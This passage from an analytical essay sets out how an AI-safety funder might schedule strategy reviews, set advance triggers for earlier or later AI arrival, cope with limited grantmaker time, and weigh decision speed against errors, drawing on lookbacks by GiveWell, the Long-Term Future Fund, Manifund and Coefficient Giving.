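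There is less evidence about how often to question the strategy itself. ARIA took about six months to publish a revised plan after announcing that it had cancelled its £18 million call. A fund that reviewed its strategy every quarter could easily begin a new review before it had carried out the last decision. But two or three years between reviews would be too long when the main forecasts changed four times in eleven months.

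### Triggers

If the example fund revised its portfolio in September and METR's report came out in November, waiting for the next scheduled review would delay its response by four months. The fund therefore also needs triggers, which are observations, named in advance, that set off an earlier review.

A useful trigger specifies what the fund will observe, how large the change must be and what the fund will then do. If the fund hasn't agreed on an action in advance, the trigger only leads to a meeting, where the most worried or most persuasive person may decide the outcome. The fund also needs triggers for evidence that advanced AI will arrive later than expected, as well as sooner. If only alarming news can set off a review, the portfolio will drift towards work that assumes early arrival, even when the evidence doesn't support that shift.

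The fund should also leave a gap between the threshold for changing course and the one for changing back, so that noise in its estimates causes fewer reversals. Suppose the underlying probability of early arrival is constant, but the fund's half-yearly estimates of it have independent errors with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If the underlying probability is 50% and the fund changes course whenever its estimate crosses 50%, it will reverse itself about once a year. If it changes course at 50% and changes back only at 40%, it will reverse itself about once every three years at worst.

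A funder loses little by waiting for the higher threshold. If the forecast moved from 40% early, 40% middle and 20% late to 50%, 35% and 15%, keeping the shares that were best under the old forecast would lose less than 1% of the portfolio's value. Reversing a decision can lose far more, because people may already have left their jobs.

Reversing a funding decision quickly can do harm. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes a grant for Helen Keller Intl to expand its support for young children's vitamin A programmes into five Nigerian states. In 2022, new estimates for two of the states fell below GiveWell's funding threshold, and the charity left them shortly after starting work. GiveWell thinks this may have strained the charity's relations with the governments there, and that the lack of a handover plan may have contributed to a later fall in the number of children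 reached. Leaving could still have been right, since GiveWell's later estimates for the whole programme also fell considerably. But GiveWell is now more cautious about reacting to changes in noisy state-level data, and plans to learn more about how grantees would manage an exit.

### Two triggers for the example fund

The fund currently gives early arrival a 40% probability. It could adopt these two triggers:

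| | Faster progress than expected | Slower progress than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A group independent of the AI companies tests whether AI can design new safety evaluations | An independent group measures the best AI system's time horizon twice, a year apart, on the same tasks |
| Threshold | The group's staff judge at least a quarter of the AI's designs useful | The time horizon has less than tripled |
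| Deadline for the review | Two weeks | Two months |
| The fund acts if it then puts early arrival at | 50% or more | 25% or less |
| Action | Offer Project B $3 million to write up unfinished theory for AI researchers; make no new grants with lead times over two years; raise A's share of unpromised money from 39% to 50% | Offer Project B a two-year extension; let short grants for monitoring tools end on schedule; cut A's share of unpromised money from 39% to 23% |
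| It changes back when a scheduled review puts early arrival at | 40% or less | 35% or more |

The new shares are calculated from the earlier scores, assuming square-root returns. The probabilities are 50%, 35% and 15% for faster progress, and 25%, 40% and 35% for slower progress.

In November, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If AI became good at designing evaluations, one of the main reasons to expect a later arrival would be much weaker.

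The trigger for slower progress uses growth in the time horizon because growth can be measured more reliably than the level. If every measurement is double the true value, the ratio between two measurements is still correct. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Faisal reported, grows tenfold in a year. At the average pace since 2019, a doubling every seven months, it grows a little more than threefold. Growth of less than threefold in a year would therefore mean that progress had fallen below its long-run average.

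This trigger could give a false alarm if the test had too few tasks that were difficult for the best systems, as happened with METR's older test. The fund should ignore any comparison in which the best system is close to the top of what the test can measure.

Crossing a threshold triggers a review, but the fund changes its priorities only if its own probability estimate has also moved far enough. This protects the fund from reacting to a badly run test, but it also gives staff room to explain away bad news. Staff should therefore publish their revised estimate with a short explanation, even if they decide to change nothing.

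The deadlines differ because slower progress leaves more time to decide. The fund should replace both triggers at its yearly strategy review, since a test that is informative today may be uninformative by 2028. It should also raise the thresholds if it holds more than about one extra review a year.

### Staff time limits how much a funder can review

A fund could adopt all of these schedules without having enough staff to carry them out. Suppose a grantmaker manages 20 grants, and a proper recheck of each takes three days. Quarterly rechecks would take 240 days a year, which is more than most people work. Even yearly rechecks would take 60 days. Hazell estimates that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees and hiring, so little time would be left to find new projects to fund.

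Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it can't investigate every grantee's new funding needs every few months, as Hazell, a senior grantmaker, explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Hazell also saw plausible proposals rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

One reader doubted that there are too few grantmakers, estimating that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were grantmakers. That made 28 people for each grantmaker, which seemed manageable. Many of them work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was more relevant to count everyone who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. That seems right for Coefficient, which spends much of its time creating new organisations. The reader's objection is stronger for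 renewals of grants to well-known groups, and Coefficient already makes some of those renewals very quickly.

Coefficient Giving has responded to the shortage mainly by making decisions faster. In a comment on an earlier hiring post, *$500M+/year in GCR spending*, a junior grantmaker wrote that grants used to wait for senior staff who had little time to approve them. A typical grant now needs only one approval besides the lead grantmaker's, and Coefficient has also removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. The first grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, when its average grant was only about $37,000.

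Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026 to free staff to find founders. It had originally hoped to keep the call open indefinitely. The change makes sense if the most important projects don't yet have anyone to propose them. But it also makes Coefficient rely more on its own idea of what is missing, since outsiders have one less way to suggest something its staff haven't thought of. Coefficient expects to open more calls like this but hasn't decided when.

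A funder can also bring in more people. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows who will work as junior grantmakers and help lead investigations. They could be suited to renewals, where the funder wants someone other than the original grantmaker to look at the evidence. Manifund gives budgets to part-time "regrantors", 13 of whom gave away $2 million in 2025. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of opportunities the professional doesn't. That may be true of small first grants, but part-time regrantors seem less suited to checking a $70 million organisation every year.

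When staff time is short, a fund should spend it on reviews that could change a funding decision. Project B's value depends most on the forecast, but the fund has already promised it funding for the first two years, so frequent reviews would achieve little. Project D needs more frequent reviews, because the fund pays for it quarterly and a single product release could make it unnecessary.

### Speed and mistakes

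In 2020, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen set up Fast Grants to fund COVID-19 research quickly. According to Fortune (2023), they raised more than $50 million and gave out the first round of grants in 48 hours. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) quotes a survey in which 64% of recipients said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. Recipients have some reason to please a funder, and the survey doesn't show how many of the grants were mistakes.

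The risk of early arrival is by itself a fairly weak reason to decide in days instead of weeks. If there is a 20% chance of arrival within the year, a month's delay loses slightly less than 2% of a grant's expected value, or about $0.2 million on a $10 million grant. Another month of checking would be worth that loss if it had more than about a 2% chance of stopping a worthless grant.

But delay can also prevent a project from starting at all. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower. In such cases, a funder can often quickly approve enough money for people to leave their jobs safely, then take longer to decide on the rest. Jesse Hoogland's team, which became the interpretability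 group Timaeus, started this way. According to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, $143,200 from four Manifund regrantors let the team begin months earlier than it otherwise could have, and larger funders followed.

It would help to know whether faster decisions lead to more mistakes. One commenter on Coefficient's hiring post had the impression that AI safety funders now accept less rigorous investigations than they did a year ago. Another thought Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and wanted the organisation to reflect on it publicly. Published reviews of past grants could provide better evidence, but there are few of them and they have serious gaps.

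An outside review of the Long-Term Future Fund, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked at 23 grants worth about $800,000, at least two years after the fund had made them. Eleven had done as well as expected or better, and six had fallen short. For the other six, which had received 36% of the money, the reviewer couldn't find enough public information to judge. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. The reviewer mostly relied on quick internet searches and later learned that some grantees with no apparent output had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder could avoid much of this problem by asking grantees for a short final report.

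Manifund's 2026 review of its own regrants concentrates on successes. Manifund calculates that its early stake in Timaeus has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regrants. The stake grew because Timaeus later merged with Resolution and shared in Resolution's $160 million grant. This shows that Manifund found people whom Coefficient, a larger funder, later wanted to support, but not that their research has made AI safer. If Coefficient was wrong about Resolution, Manifund's calculation is wrong too.

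GiveWell's reviews are more thorough and include a disappointing result. GiveWell now thinks a $17 million grant for childhood vaccinations in Nigeria prevented about 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 it expected. The first $5.5 million spent under the vitamin A grant will prevent about 450 deaths, not 2,200 as first estimated. GiveWell had to correct the vaccination review less than two weeks after publishing it, because the review had underestimated the programme's effect by roughly half. So a review can contain large errors even when the outcome is as clear as deaths prevented. GiveWell's staff say in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that a larger team has let them spend more time on these reviews.

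Coefficient's grantmakers often record predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. These predictions are a good source of evidence about Coefficient's own judgement. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had scored by then. Their average Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecasts, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the grantmakers were only somewhat better than guessing. They were fairly well calibrated overall, but of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half came true. With so few predictions, this is weak evidence of overconfidence.

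Most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to make, which may explain why they weren't more informative. Grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, often when the grant came up for renewal. Renewal is a convenient time to check, but grantmakers may score themselves leniently, so it would be better for a colleague to do it.

None of these reviews compares quick decisions with slow ones. Coefficient now has enough grants to attempt that comparison. It could ask people to rate grants from before and after it changed its process, without telling them how long each investigation took, then compare the ratings of grants of similar size and type. GiveWell typically waits two or three years before looking back at a grant. An alignment funder that expects advanced AI to arrive early can't wait that long for results from its 2026 grants, so it should start now by reviewing grants from 2023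 and 2024, and check the newer ones as evidence comes in.
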